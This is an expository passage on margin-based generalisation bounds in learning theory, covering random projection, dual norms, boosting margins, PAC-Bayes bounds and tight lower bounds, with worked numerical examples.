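If the projection changes both squared lengths on the right by at most a fraction ε, and u and v have norm at most 1, the inner product changes by at most ε. The probability of failure is at most twice the probability that a single squared length changes by more than a fraction ε.

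If the inputs are rescaled so that R = 1, and ε = γ/2, an example on which w has margin γ satisfies y⟨Aw, Ax⟩ ≥ γ/2 except with a probability p that falls exponentially in γ²k. The number of dimensions k is therefore of order γ⁻² ln(1/p). Blum (2006), in *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection*, concludes that a problem with margin γ is "really" a problem in about 1/γ² dimensions, ignoring the logarithm.

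Because A does not depend on the data, the linear classifiers on the projected inputs form a class fixed in advance, and the VC bound applies to them with k in place of d. For separable data, Vempala's notes give a sample size of order 1/(γ²ε), up to logarithms, where ε is now the target error. Blum credits Arriaga and Vempala with bringing the method into learning theory in 1999. Their journal version, *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning* (2006), describes the sample size as constant whatever the number of attributes, which is true once the margin and the target error are fixed. The method also saves computation. The learning algorithm in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) begins with a random projection because its running time and sample size would otherwise grow too much with d.

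The random projection argument has poor constants, though. For γ = 0.1, Vempala's inequality requires about 10,100 dimensions to keep 99% of the examples at margin γ/2 on average, and about 22,900 to keep all of a sample of 10,000 at that margin with 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, a VC bound is vacuous in either number of dimensions. Random projection therefore explains how the required sample grows with 1/γ, but not why the margin bound is useful with 10,000 examples.

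The projection argument also has a gap, because the VC bound applies to a classifier trained after the projection, whereas w is trained on the original inputs. This w depends on the data, and no single projection A suits every possible w. Larsen and Schalburg address this by averaging over many projections and rounding Aw to a finite grid, as part of the sharper bound discussed later.

A kernel's feature space can have infinitely many dimensions, so nobody can write down the matrix A. Blum describes a substitute that needs only inner products. If (8/ε)(1/γ² + ln(1/δ)) examples are drawn at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ, some linear combination of them classifies all but a fraction ε of the distribution correctly with margin γ/2. For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that takes about 8,200 examples.

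Projecting to a single dimension goes too far, because Vempala estimates that the chance of a random line keeping the classes apart shrinks exponentially with d. But Blum shows that even one random direction h carries some information. Suppose the true separator w\* has margin γ on a positive example x of length 1. Only the part of h in the plane of w\* and x matters, and its direction in that plane is uniformly random. If h is within 90° of w\*, it therefore misclassifies x with probability at most ½ − γ/π, and the same bound holds for negative examples. A random guess at the boundary is thus slightly better than chance in any number of dimensions, and boosting, which combines weak classifiers, can build an accurate classifier from such guesses.

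### Where R²/γ² comes from

The arguments agree because each involves comparing the margin with a random fluctuation. If k points are labelled with margin γ, their signed sum has length at least kγ, but with random signs the length is typically at most R√k. After projection to k dimensions, inner products with a unit vector have errors of order R/√k, which must be smaller than γ. In both comparisons, the two quantities are equal at k = R²/γ². With D = R²/γ², the main term of the margin bound is 2√(D/n), which has the same form as the VC rate √(d/n).

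The link between signed sums and shattering also holds in other spaces. *The shattering dimension of sets of linear functionals* shows that in infinite-dimensional normed spaces, the growth rate of randomly signed sums determines the fat-shattering dimension.

The same number limits how many mistakes the perceptron makes. The perceptron is an algorithm from the 1950s that adds yx to w each time it misclassifies an example. If some unit vector w\* separates the data with margin γ, each mistake raises ⟨w, w\*⟩ by at least γ. Each mistake also raises ‖w‖² by at most R², because the cross term 2y⟨w, x⟩ is never positive when the example is misclassified. After M mistakes, Mγ ≤ ⟨w, w\*⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√M, so M is at most R²/γ².

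### What "dimension-free" does not promise

The bound has no d in it, but R and γ may depend on d, so extra dimensions are harmless in the bound only if they don't make the inputs much longer relative to the margin. Suppose that one coordinate of the input equals the label and the others are standard Gaussian noise. The informative coordinate alone gives margin 1. Each of the d coordinates has mean square 1, so R is about √d and the main term 2R/(γ√n) becomes 2√(d/n), no better than the VC rate. (Gaussian inputs have no maximum length, but Sutherland's version of the bound needs only the mean squared length.) With 10,000 examples, the term is 0.2 for d = 100 and 2 for d = 10,000. If instead each noise coordinate has variance 1/d, the total noise has length about 1 and the term stays near 0.028 for any d.

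Random labels on orthonormal inputs, which have length 1 and are all at right angles, are a useful check on the theory. Suppose the inputs are drawn from a set of orthonormal vectors so large that repeats are rare, and a coin flip decides each label. The vector w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/√n then separates the examples, with norm 1 and margin 1/√n on each. No separator of norm 1 has a larger margin, because the signed sum y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ has length √n, which limits the average margin to 1/√n. With R = 1 and γ = 1/√n, the main term is exactly 2 for every n.

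The bound is vacuous here, as it should be, because a new input is almost always orthogonal to w and its label is a coin flip, which no classifier can predict. The bound stays vacuous if w fits only a fraction q of the sample. The margin on that part can then rise to 1/√(qn), which lowers the main term to 2√q, but the margin loss rises to 1 − q, and the total 1 − q + 2√q is still above 1.

Now suppose each input is 0.3yᵢu + 0.954eᵢ, where the unit vector u is the same for every input and the unit vectors eᵢ are orthogonal to u and to each other. The inputs still have length 1 and are still linearly independent, so the VC bound is vacuous. The next table compares the labels yᵢ with coin flips on the same 10,000 inputs.

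| Labels | Best margin | 2R/(γ√n) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shared direction | 0.30 | 0.067 | about 0 |
| Coin flips | about 0.01 | about 2 (vacuous) | ½ |

Both rows have the same inputs and the same n, d and R, and a linear classifier reaches zero training error in both, so only the margin distinguishes them. Researchers later used the same comparison between real and random labels to test explanations of generalisation in neural networks.

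The inner products between inputs determine which labellings have wide margins. For linearly independent inputs with matrix of inner products G, the w of smallest norm with ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ for all i has squared norm yᵀG⁻¹y. Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2010), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning*, proved that every labelling has a margin of at least γ exactly when γ²yᵀG⁻¹y ≤ 1 for every labelling y. Two unit inputs with inner product 0.99 can have a margin of about 0.998 if their labels agree, but only 0.071 if they differ. A wide margin is therefore evidence that similar inputs have the same label. Orthogonal inputs have no such similarity, so every labelling has the same margin.

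With kernels, the margin can become small even though R stays fixed. A Gaussian kernel maps every input to a vector of length 1 in infinitely many dimensions, with inner products that fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart. If the kernel is very narrow, the n training inputs become nearly orthonormal, and the best margin is close to 1/√n whatever the labels are.

High-dimensional Gaussian noise has a similar effect in an example from Sabato and colleagues. Two classes have centres at distance v on either side of the boundary, with standard Gaussian noise around each centre. With v = 10 and d = 1,000,000, the best boundary is ten standard deviations from each centre and almost never errs. But a sample of 10,000 such inputs is so close to orthogonal that every labelling has a margin of roughly 9 or more, so a margin of 5 on this sample is no evidence of low test error. Sabato and colleagues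 proved that a learner who only minimises the number of examples with margin below v/2 needs a sample of order d/v², up to logarithmic factors, because with fewer examples some classifiers that meet this criterion have high test error. Any guarantee that covers all classifiers with the given margin must therefore depend on d. But a method that averages each class and assigns new inputs to the nearer average has a test error of about 2.5% here with 400 examples.

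R²/γ² can also greatly overstate the difficulty of learning. In *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2012) point out that the bounds based on d and on the norm are each the best possible in the worst case, but that neither bound, nor the smaller of the two, is tight for every distribution. Their 2010 paper gives the example of an input with 1,001 independent coordinates, one with variance 1,000 and the rest with variance 0.001. At γ = 1, the dimension and the mean squared norm divided by γ² are both 1,001. Both overstate the difficulty, because the 1,000 low-variance coordinates have a total variance of only 1.

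They replace both numbers with the margin-adapted dimension, the smallest k for which the variances along the principal directions, leaving out the k largest, add up to at most γ²k. In this example it is 1. For inputs with light tails whose coordinates are independent after a suitable rotation, they proved that this dimension determines, up to constant and logarithmic factors, how many examples a margin-based learner needs to reach a fixed error well below chance.

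## How the choice of norm changes the guarantee

Only step 5 of the derivation uses the norm of w, and it works for any norm if R is the largest dual norm of the inputs. By the definition of the dual norm, written ‖·‖\* here, weights of norm at most 1 can match the random signs to a degree of exactly ‖S‖\*/n, where S is the signed sum of the inputs. So for any choice of norm, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w of norm 1 satisfies

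test error ≤ margin loss at γ + (2/γ) · E‖S‖\*/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The bound depends on the length of S in the dual norm. The triangle inequality gives only ‖S‖\* ≤ nR, which makes the main term 2R/γ however large n is. That is at least 2, because no margin exceeds R, so a useful bound needs the randomly signed terms of S to cancel. Whether they do depends on the norm. In the Euclidean norm they do, and S has length about R√n instead of nR.

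### A condition for cancellation

Kakade and colleagues found a condition that is enough. Some function F of the weights must be strongly convex with respect to the chosen norm. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Strong convexity with constant κ requires a gap below that line, which grows with the distance between the points:

F(αu + (1 − α)v) ≤ αF(u) + (1 − α)F(v) − (κ/2) α(1 − α) ‖u − v‖²

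for all u and v and every α between 0 and 1. If the smallest value of F is 0 and F is at most c on the whole class, the Rademacher complexity of the linear functions is at most R√(2c/(κn)).

The proof uses the conjugate function F\*(θ), the largest value of ⟨w, θ⟩ − F(w) over all w. This definition gives t⟨w, S⟩ ≤ F(w) + F\*(tS) for any t > 0. If F is strongly convex, F\* cannot curve upwards too sharply:

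F\*(θ + η) ≤ F\*(θ) + ⟨∇F\*(θ), η⟩ + ‖η‖\*²/(2κ).

We build up tS by adding one signed input at a time, so that η = tσᵢxᵢ at each step. The middle term averages to zero because the new sign is independent of the earlier ones, and the last term is at most t²R²/(2κ). Since F\*(0) = 0, the mean of F\*(tS) after n steps is at most nt²R²/(2κ). The mean of the largest ⟨w, S⟩ is therefore at most c/t + ntR²/(2κ). Choosing t to minimise this bound gives R√(2cn/κ), and dividing by n gives the result.

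With the Euclidean norm and F(w) = ‖w‖², κ is 2 and c is 1, so the theorem recovers R/√n. It also covers the ℓq norms, (|w₁|^q + … + |w_d|^q)^(1/q), for q between 1 and 2. The dual of ℓq is the ℓp norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the complexity is at most R√((p − 1)/n). This bound does not contain d, but the factor √(p − 1) grows as q approaches 1, from 1.4 at q = 1.5 to 3.2 at q = 1.1. Awasthi and colleagues reduced the factor at q = 1.1 to about 2.1, and showed that no factor independent of d can stay finite all the way to q = 1.

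### The ℓ1 norm and its logarithm

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and its dual norm is the largest absolute coordinate of the input. The squared ℓ1 norm is not strongly convex, because it equals 1 at (1, 0), at (0, 1) and at every point on the line segment between them. A strongly convex function that equals 1 at both ends of the segment would be less than 1 in between.

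Kakade and colleagues avoid this problem by using an entropy. For non-negative weights that add up to 1, let F(w) be the sum of wⱼ ln(d·wⱼ). F ranges from 0, when all the weights are equal, to ln d, when a single weight is 1. F is strongly convex with κ = 1, so the complexity is at most R√(2 ln(d)/n). Adding a negated copy of every coordinate allows negative weights and changes d to 2d in the bound.

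The logarithm arises because the dual norm of S is its largest coordinate in absolute value, and each of the d coordinates is a random walk of n steps of length at most R. The chance that one walk ends more than sR√n from its start is at most 2·exp(−s²/2). The largest of the d distances is on average at most √(2 ln(2d)) times R√n. This factor is 3.3 for 100 coordinates, 5.4 for a million and 7.5 for 10¹². The number of examples needed grows with the square of the factor, so going from 100 features to 10¹² multiplies it by only about five.

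An example from Awasthi and colleagues shows that the logarithm is necessary. They take d = 2ⁿ coordinates, one for each pattern of signs on the n examples. Whatever the random signs are, one coordinate matches them all, so the complexity is 1 for every n. They note that this many coordinates would be unrealistic in most applications.

Prior knowledge about which features are useful can tighten the bound. Kakade and colleagues let the analyst give each feature j a prior weight μⱼ before seeing the data, with weights that sum to 1. For a classifier that uses only feature j, ln(1/μⱼ) then replaces ln d in the bound. The bound can therefore be informative even with infinitely many features, as long as the useful ones don't have very small prior weights.

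### Sparse and dense targets

For any w, the ℓ1 norm is between 1 and √d times the Euclidean norm. For any x, the Euclidean norm is between 1 and √d times the largest coordinate. Either pair of norms can therefore give a ratio R/γ up to √d times smaller than the other. Zhang's *Margin-based generalization error bounds for classification* works out a case where the ℓ1 pair is better by this factor, apart from the logarithm, and sets the reverse case as an exercise.

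Two invented problems with 10,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions show both outcomes. In the sparse problem, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and the label y equals the first coordinate, so w has a single non-zero weight. In the dense problem, each input is 0.6yu + 0.8eⱼ, where u is the unit vector whose coordinates are all 0.01, and eⱼ has a 1 in a random position j and 0 elsewhere. The label contributes only ±0.006 to each coordinate, and the natural w gives them all equal weight.

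| Target | Norm of w | R | γ | Main term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Euclidean | 100 | 1 | 2.00 (vacuous) |
| Sparse | ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 0.089 |
| Dense | Euclidean | 1.005 | 0.592 | 0.034 |
| Dense | ℓ1 | 0.806 | 0.0059 | 12.1 (vacuous) |

In the sparse problem, the 9,999 irrelevant coordinates give the inputs a large Euclidean norm but don't change their largest coordinate. In the dense problem, an ℓ1 norm of 1 limits w to a total weight of 1 across 10,000 coordinates, so the margin is tiny, and the inputs still have one large coordinate.

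Real targets are often somewhere in between. Suppose the coordinates are again +1 or −1 and the label is the majority vote of k of them, with k odd. Then R/γ is k for the ℓ1 pair and √(dk) for the Euclidean pair. With the logarithm included, the ℓ1 bound is better when k is less than d/(2 ln(2d)), which is about 505 for d = 10,000.

An analyst who doesn't know which kind of target to expect can compute both bounds with failure probability δ/2 and report the smaller one.

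### Kernels

Kernel methods use the Euclidean norm for both the weights and the features, even when the feature space is infinite-dimensional. A kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of the feature vectors of x and x′, so R², the largest squared norm of a feature vector, is the largest value of k(x, x). If w is a linear combination of the training feature vectors with coefficients aᵢ, its squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs (i, j). The bound can therefore be calculated from kernel values without computing the feature vectors.

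With the Euclidean norm, we can restrict w to linear combinations of the training feature vectors, because removing any part of w at right angles to all of them reduces the norm without changing the training margins. With the ℓ1 norm, removing that part can increase the norm, so the usual kernel trick is not available for ℓ1 margins.

The polynomial classifiers that Guyon and colleagues trained on digits show how a richer feature space affects the bound. If the pixel vectors have length at most 1, the kernel (1 + ⟨x, x′⟩)^q has R² = 2^q. Going from order four to order five multiplies the number of parameters by about 256, but R rises only from 4 to 5.7. The bound doesn't get worse if the margin also grows by 41%.

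### Limits on the largest weight and on the spectral norm

Limiting the size of each weight separately is not enough to guarantee generalisation in any dimension. Such a limit bounds the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coordinates of the input. Suppose the n inputs are e₁, …, eₙ, each with a single coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, so that each has dual norm 1. The coordinates of S are then the random signs, so their absolute values add up to n and the complexity is n/n = 1. The weight vector whose coordinates equal the signs has ℓ∞ norm 1 and fits them perfectly.

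The complexity starts to fall only when n exceeds d and the inputs have to repeat. Each coordinate of S is then a random walk of about n/d steps, so its typical size is √(n/d). The absolute values of the d coordinates add up to about √(nd), and dividing by n gives a complexity of about √(d/n), which is the VC rate again. Awasthi and colleagues' upper bound for this norm, R√(min(n, d)/n), has the same form.

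When w is measured by its largest weight, no proof can guarantee a test error below ½ from R/γ and n alone. Suppose again that coin flips label orthonormal inputs, this time drawn from a long list of the vectors eᵢ. If no input repeats, the vector w = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ has largest weight 1 and margin 1 on every training example. R/γ is then 1, its smallest possible value, but the test error is still ½.

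ℓq norms with q between 2 and infinity lie between these cases. On the same orthogonal inputs, the dual norm of S is n^(1/p), so the complexity is n^(−1/q). The next table gives bounds on the complexity for R = 1, n = 10,000 and a million dimensions. R and γ also change with the norm, so a smaller number here does not by itself mean a better guarantee.

| Norm of w | Norm of x | Bound on complexity | Value |
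|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | √(2 ln(2d)/n) | 0.054 |
| ℓ1.5 | ℓ3 | √(2/n) | 0.014 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | ℓ2 | 1/√n | 0.010 |
| ℓ4 | ℓ4/3 | n^(−1/4) while n ≤ d | 0.100 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 1 while n ≤ d | 1.000 |

The spectral norm of a weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, fails in the same way. Suppose W turns each input into a vector of d outputs, and the i-th output gives the score of the i-th example, much as a multiclass classifier has one output per class. For the inputs e₁, …, eₙ, the matrix with the random signs on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere matches every sign. It lengthens no vector, so its spectral norm is 1, and the complexity is 1 until n exceeds d. The Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm of all the entries together, is √n for this matrix. Limiting the Frobenius norm to 1 would shrink each diagonal entry, and therefore the complexity,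 to 1/√n.

The difficulty disappears with a single fixed output, because ⟨u, Wx⟩ is a linear function of x whose weights have norm at most ‖u‖ times the spectral norm of W, so the Euclidean bound applies. In *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) proved that the difficulty returns when a network sets the negative entries of Wx to zero before multiplying by u. In high dimensions, the number of points that such networks can label in every way with a given margin grows in proportion to the number of rows of W.

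A matrix with m rows and m columns whose entries are random signs divided by √m has a spectral norm of about 2 for any large m, because the signs cancel. Replacing the entries by their absolute values removes the cancellation and raises the spectral norm to √m, or 100 for m = 10,000. A limit on the Frobenius norm is enough for a guarantee that does not depend on the number of rows, and Vardi and colleagues found that even a limit on the spectral norm is enough if the activation function is sufficiently smooth. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) extends the negative result for networks to every Schatten p-norm (the ℓp norm of a matrix's singular values) with p above 2.

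### Boosting and the dispute over ℓ1 margins

The ℓ1 bound became important through boosting, which combines many weak classifiers by weighted vote. If h₁, …, h_d are all the available base classifiers, the vote is a linear classifier on the vector (h₁(x), …, h_d(x)), whose coordinates are +1 or −1. When the voting weights add up to 1, the margin is the total weight of the correct votes minus that of the wrong ones. R is 1, and d is the number of available base classifiers, including those given zero weight.

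*Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) tries to explain why the test error of AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, can keep falling after the training error reaches zero. AdaBoost adds one base classifier at a time and concentrates on the examples that earlier ones misclassified most. On a set of letter images, a single decision tree had a test error of 13.8%. With five trees, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4%. With 1,000 trees, which had more than two million nodes in total, the test error was 3.1%. A bound based on the size of the combined classifier predicts that the test error should eventually rise.

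The training error was zero after five trees, but the margins kept growing as more trees were added. The share of training examples with margins below 0.5 fell from 7.7% after five trees to zero after 100. Schapire and colleagues proved that the test error is at most the margin loss plus a term of order √(ln(n) ln(d)/(γ²n)), regardless of how many trees vote.

Schapire and colleagues prove their bound by replacing the weighted vote with a small random sample of voters. They draw N base classifiers with probabilities equal to their weights and take the plain average of their votes. On any one example, the probability that this average differs from the full vote by more than γ/2 falls exponentially in Nγ², so N of order ln(n)/γ² is enough. With d base classifiers, there are at most d^N such averages, few enough for one bound to cover them all. Kakade and colleagues later used a Rademacher argument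 to remove the factor √(ln n). Schapire and colleagues called their own bounds too loose for practical predictions, since they become meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples.

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested whether larger margins lead to lower test error. He used arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost whose smallest margin converges to the largest possible value. He also proved a sharper bound for the case where every training margin is at least γ. With decision trees of 16 leaves, arc-gv had larger margins than AdaBoost throughout the sample, yet it did worse on test data almost every time. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

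Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds of boosting on five datasets and got the same result. They found that arc-gv had chosen deeper trees than AdaBoost. Breiman had fixed the number of leaves, but there are many more 16-leaf trees if deep ones are allowed. Each cell of the table gives the figure for AdaBoost first and the figure for arc-gv second.

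| Dataset | Average tree depth | Smallest margin | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 7.86 / 9.71 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 2.46 / 3.04 |
| Ionosphere | 7.23 / 8.89 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 3.46 / 7.69 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 7.41 / 7.47 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 1.76 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.70 / 7.39 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 2.04 / 2.38 |
| Splice | 6.67 / 7.12 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 3.18 / 3.45 |

The margin bound grows with the number of possible base classifiers, so a larger margin from a richer set of trees need not give a smaller bound. Individual arc-gv trees also had a slightly larger gap between training and test error on all five datasets. But tree depth is a weak explanation for arc-gv's error on the digits 1 and 7, which was nearly twice as high even though the trees were almost equally deep.

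Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, trees with a single split, which are all equally complex. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five datasets. Arc-gv's smallest margin was larger than AdaBoost's on three of the five, but its average margin was far lower on all five, for instance 0.07 against 0.27 on the breast cancer data. The bound allows some examples to have small margins, so the overall distribution of margins can matter more than the smallest one. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues reached a similar view with a bound that is sharper than Breiman's and based on a different summary of the margins. Reyzin and Schapire left open whether any set of equally complex base classifiers would give arc-gv larger margins overall. If one did and arc-gv still had the higher test error, that would be strong evidence against the margin explanation.

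The bound is too loose to settle the question on data this small. There are about ten million shapes of tree with 16 leaves. If each of the 15 splits came from a fixed list of only 100, there would be about 6 × 10⁴¹ possible trees, counting the labels on the leaves. With the 315 training examples of the ionosphere data, the main term of the ℓ1 bound is then about 1.6 for arc-gv and 2.0 for AdaBoost. Both values exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for both algorithms, and the value is smaller for arc-gv even though its test error is higher.

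In November 2025 the theory for a finite set of base classifiers became tight. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, proved that if L is the margin loss at γ and D = ln(d)/γ², the test error is at most

L + C · ( √( L · ln(e/L) · D/n ) + ln(n/D) · D/n ),

where C is an unspecified constant and the formula leaves out small terms for δ. The best earlier bound had ln n in place of ln(e/L). For L = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the change reduces the square-root term by about 40%. An existing lower bound has the same form, so for almost all sample sizes no guarantee based only on L, γ, d and n can be better by more than a constant factor. The corresponding question for infinite sets of base classifiers with finite VC dimension is still open.

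This tightness confirms that the guarantee depends on the number of base classifiers and on how many examples fall below each margin, the two quantities Reyzin and Schapire used to explain Breiman's result. But it concerns the worst distribution, so it doesn't determine which algorithm will perform best on a given dataset.

### Moving the centre of the class

All these bounds are tighter for weight vectors with a smaller norm. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that this is not evidence that such classifiers are simpler and therefore more likely to be right. Adding one fixed function f to every function in a class leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, because f contributes the same sum of σᵢf(xᵢ) whichever member is chosen, and that sum averages to zero.

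The weight vectors within distance B of a fixed w₀ have the same complexity as those within distance B of zero. With the functional margin fixed at 1, the main term of the bound is 2RB/√n for both classes. Suppose R = 1, n = 10,000 and w has norm 100. A class centred at zero must have B of at least 100 to contain w, so the main term is at least 2 and the bound is vacuous. If w is within distance 1 of some w₀ that the analyst fixed before seeing the data, B can be 1 and the main term is 0.02. Kakade and colleagues noted in 2008 that their theorem allows any fixed centre.

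Ebtekar and colleagues point out that VC dimension behaves the same way, since reversing every classifier's predictions on a fixed set of inputs doesn't change it. They illustrate the consequence with whole numbers modulo 19. Suppose f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The functions x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit these values, but at x = 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Each belongs to a class of 361 functions, so a bound based on class size is the same for both. A small class keeps the test error close to the training error, but the theory does not identify a small class that contains a good classifier.

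This argument can fail when there are several outputs. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, study functions f(Wx), where W is a matrix and f combines the outputs into one number without changing too abruptly. If W lies within a fixed Frobenius distance of zero, a finite sample is enough whatever the size of the matrix, although the sample may have to be exponentially large. No such guarantee exists around some other centres W₀, even ones with a very small spectral norm. For a linear classifier, the contraction step removes the ramp first, so shifting the centre only adds a fixed function to the output. In f(Wx), the shift changes the input to f, and its effect generally depends on W.

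For linear classifiers, a preference for small norms is therefore an assumption about the data, namely that some w with a small norm gives most examples a functional margin of at least 1. The choice of norm is part of the assumption, since limiting the ℓ1 norm suits a target with few relevant features, while limiting the Euclidean norm suits one with many. If the assumption is wrong, the theorem still holds, but no w with a small norm will have a low margin loss, so the bound will be too large to be useful.

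If the assumption is right, the guarantee is as strong as before. Suppose some w of Euclidean norm 1 has a margin above γ on every input the distribution can produce, with R/γ = 10. The maximum-margin classifier then also has a training margin above γ. With about 180,000 examples, its test error is at most 5% with 95% confidence, whether the inputs have ten coordinates or infinitely many.

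## How fast the guarantee improves with data, and the best possible rate

The basic margin bound adds 2R/(γ√n) to the margin loss, so halving that term takes four times as many examples. If every training example has a margin above γ, other bounds have a main term of about R²/(γ²n), and halving it takes only about twice as many. With D = R²/γ² as before, suppose D = 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the slow rate √(D/n) falls to 1% at a million examples, and the fast rate D/n does so at 10,000.

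### Why rare errors are easier to estimate

The difference arises because training error varies less when errors are rare. If we fix a classifier with test error p before drawing a sample of n examples, its training error typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 examples, that is 0.004 if p is 0.2, but about 0.0003 if p is 0.001.

A classifier with no training errors is the extreme case. If its true error rate is p, it makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is at most e^(−pn), so it is below δ once p exceeds ln(1/δ)/n. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.0003. The confidence term in the basic bound is 0.012, about forty times larger, because McDiarmid's inequality does not use the variance.

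Chernoff's inequality covers the cases in between. If q is the training error and a = ln(1/δ)/n, then with probability at least 1 − δ we have p ≤ q + √(2pa). Solving for p gives

p ≤ q + √(2qa) + 2a.

For a fixed q above zero, the square-root term dominates and shrinks like 1/√n. When q = 0, only 2a remains. Theorists call guarantees of this form first-order bounds.

To make a bound hold for N classifiers at once, we replace δ with δ/N, which adds ln N to ln(1/δ). There are infinitely many linear classifiers, but a margin of γ lets us round each one to a member of a finite set whose size has a logarithm of roughly D. So if L is the margin loss at γ, we should expect a bound of about L + √(LD/n) + D/n. Most of the work since 2003 has been on the logarithmic factors that multiply D.

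### A bound from adding noise to w

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomly drawn classifier. The analyst fixes a prior distribution P over weight vectors before seeing the data, and afterwards picks any distribution Q, which may depend on the data. In the version in lecture notes from the University of Washington, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average test error under Q ≤ q + √(2qκ) + 2κ,  with κ = ( KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ) ) / n.

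Here q is the average training error under Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P.

To get a margin bound, let v be w plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in every coordinate, and let P be the distribution of the noise alone. The divergence is then ‖w‖²/(2s²) in any number of dimensions, which is 1/(2s²) when w has norm 1. The noise vector may be very long if d is large, but only its component along x affects the prediction. That component changes the inner product by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation at most sR.

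Count v as wrong on an example if y⟨v, x⟩ ≤ γ/2, and set s = γ/(R√(8 ln n)). The noise then shifts a given inner product by more than γ/2 in a given direction with probability at most 1/(2n). A training example on which w has a margin above γ therefore counts as an error for v with probability at most 1/(2n), so q ≤ L + 1/(2n). Conversely, wherever w is wrong, v counts as wrong with probability at least 1 − 1/(2n), so the test error of w is at most 1/(2n) above the average for v. Since 1/(2s²) = 4D ln n, we get

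test error ≤ L + 1/n + √( (2L + 1/n)κ ) + 2κ,  with κ = ( 4D ln n + ln((n + 1)/δ) ) / n.

This has the expected form, but with D ln n in place of D. The logarithm arises because the noise must be small enough to disturb fewer than one example in n.

If the margin loss is zero, a cruder argument gives a tighter bound. By symmetry, v misclassifies each point that w misclassifies with probability at least 1/2, so the test error of w is at most twice the average test error of v. With s = γ/(3R), v misclassifies any training example with probability at most 0.00135. For R = 1, γ = 0.1, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the test error is then at most 4.3%, compared with 8.7% from the basic bound. But if the margin loss is 5%, the basic bound is still better at this sample size. It gives 13.7%, while the noise argument gives about 15.3% even with the best choice of s.

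*Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* (McAllester, 2003) put an earlier PAC-Bayes margin bound into explicit form, which allowed a comparison with the fat-shattering bounds, and showed that the PAC-Bayes bound was much tighter. McAllester's version has an extra term, √((ln n + ln(1/δ))/n), which shrinks at the slow rate even when L = 0 and is 0.015 at n = 60,000. The derivation above avoids this term by using an inequality whose square root contains the training error.

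The step from the noisy v back to w is called derandomisation. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, point out that one margin-based version of this step leaves an error that does not vanish as n grows. In the argument above the error does vanish, because s shrinks as n grows. They propose a method for smooth losses that needs no margin. It takes the difference between the loss at the mean weight vector and the average loss under the noise, and adds to the bound only a term for how much that difference can vary between the sample and the distribution.

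### What no uniform guarantee can beat

Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, proved a bound of the same form by random projection, for all γ at once:

test error ≤ L + c · ( √( L · (D ln n + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (D ln n + ln(1/δ))/n ),

where c is an unspecified constant. Apart from constants, it improves on the basic bound when L is below 1/ln n, or about 9% at n = 60,000.

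They also showed that the logarithm in the last term is unavoidable for a guarantee that covers every w. The proof builds a w that is wrong only on inputs missing from the sample. The version below uses numbers adapted to R = 1 and n = 60,000.

Take 12,000 equally likely inputs, all labelled +1. Each has two non-zero coordinates, both equal to 1/√2, one shared by every input and one private to it. In 60,000 random draws, each input appears five times on average, but about 81 inputs never appear. Pick 48 of the inputs that never appear. Let w have weight 1/7 on the shared coordinate, −1/7 on the private coordinates of those 48 inputs, and zero elsewhere.

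This w has 49 non-zero weights of size 1/7, so its norm is 1. Its margin on every training example is 1/(7√2), or about 0.101. On the 48 chosen inputs the two weights cancel, so the inner product is zero, which counts as a mistake. The test error is therefore 48/12,000, or 0.4%. Any bound that holds for every w with margins above 0.1 must be at least 0.4% at this sample size, whereas D/n is 0.17%.

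In general, w can be wrong on a number of inputs proportional to D. The adversary chooses the smallest total number of inputs for which the sample still misses about D of them, roughly n/ln(n/D). The test error is then of order D ln(n/D)/n.

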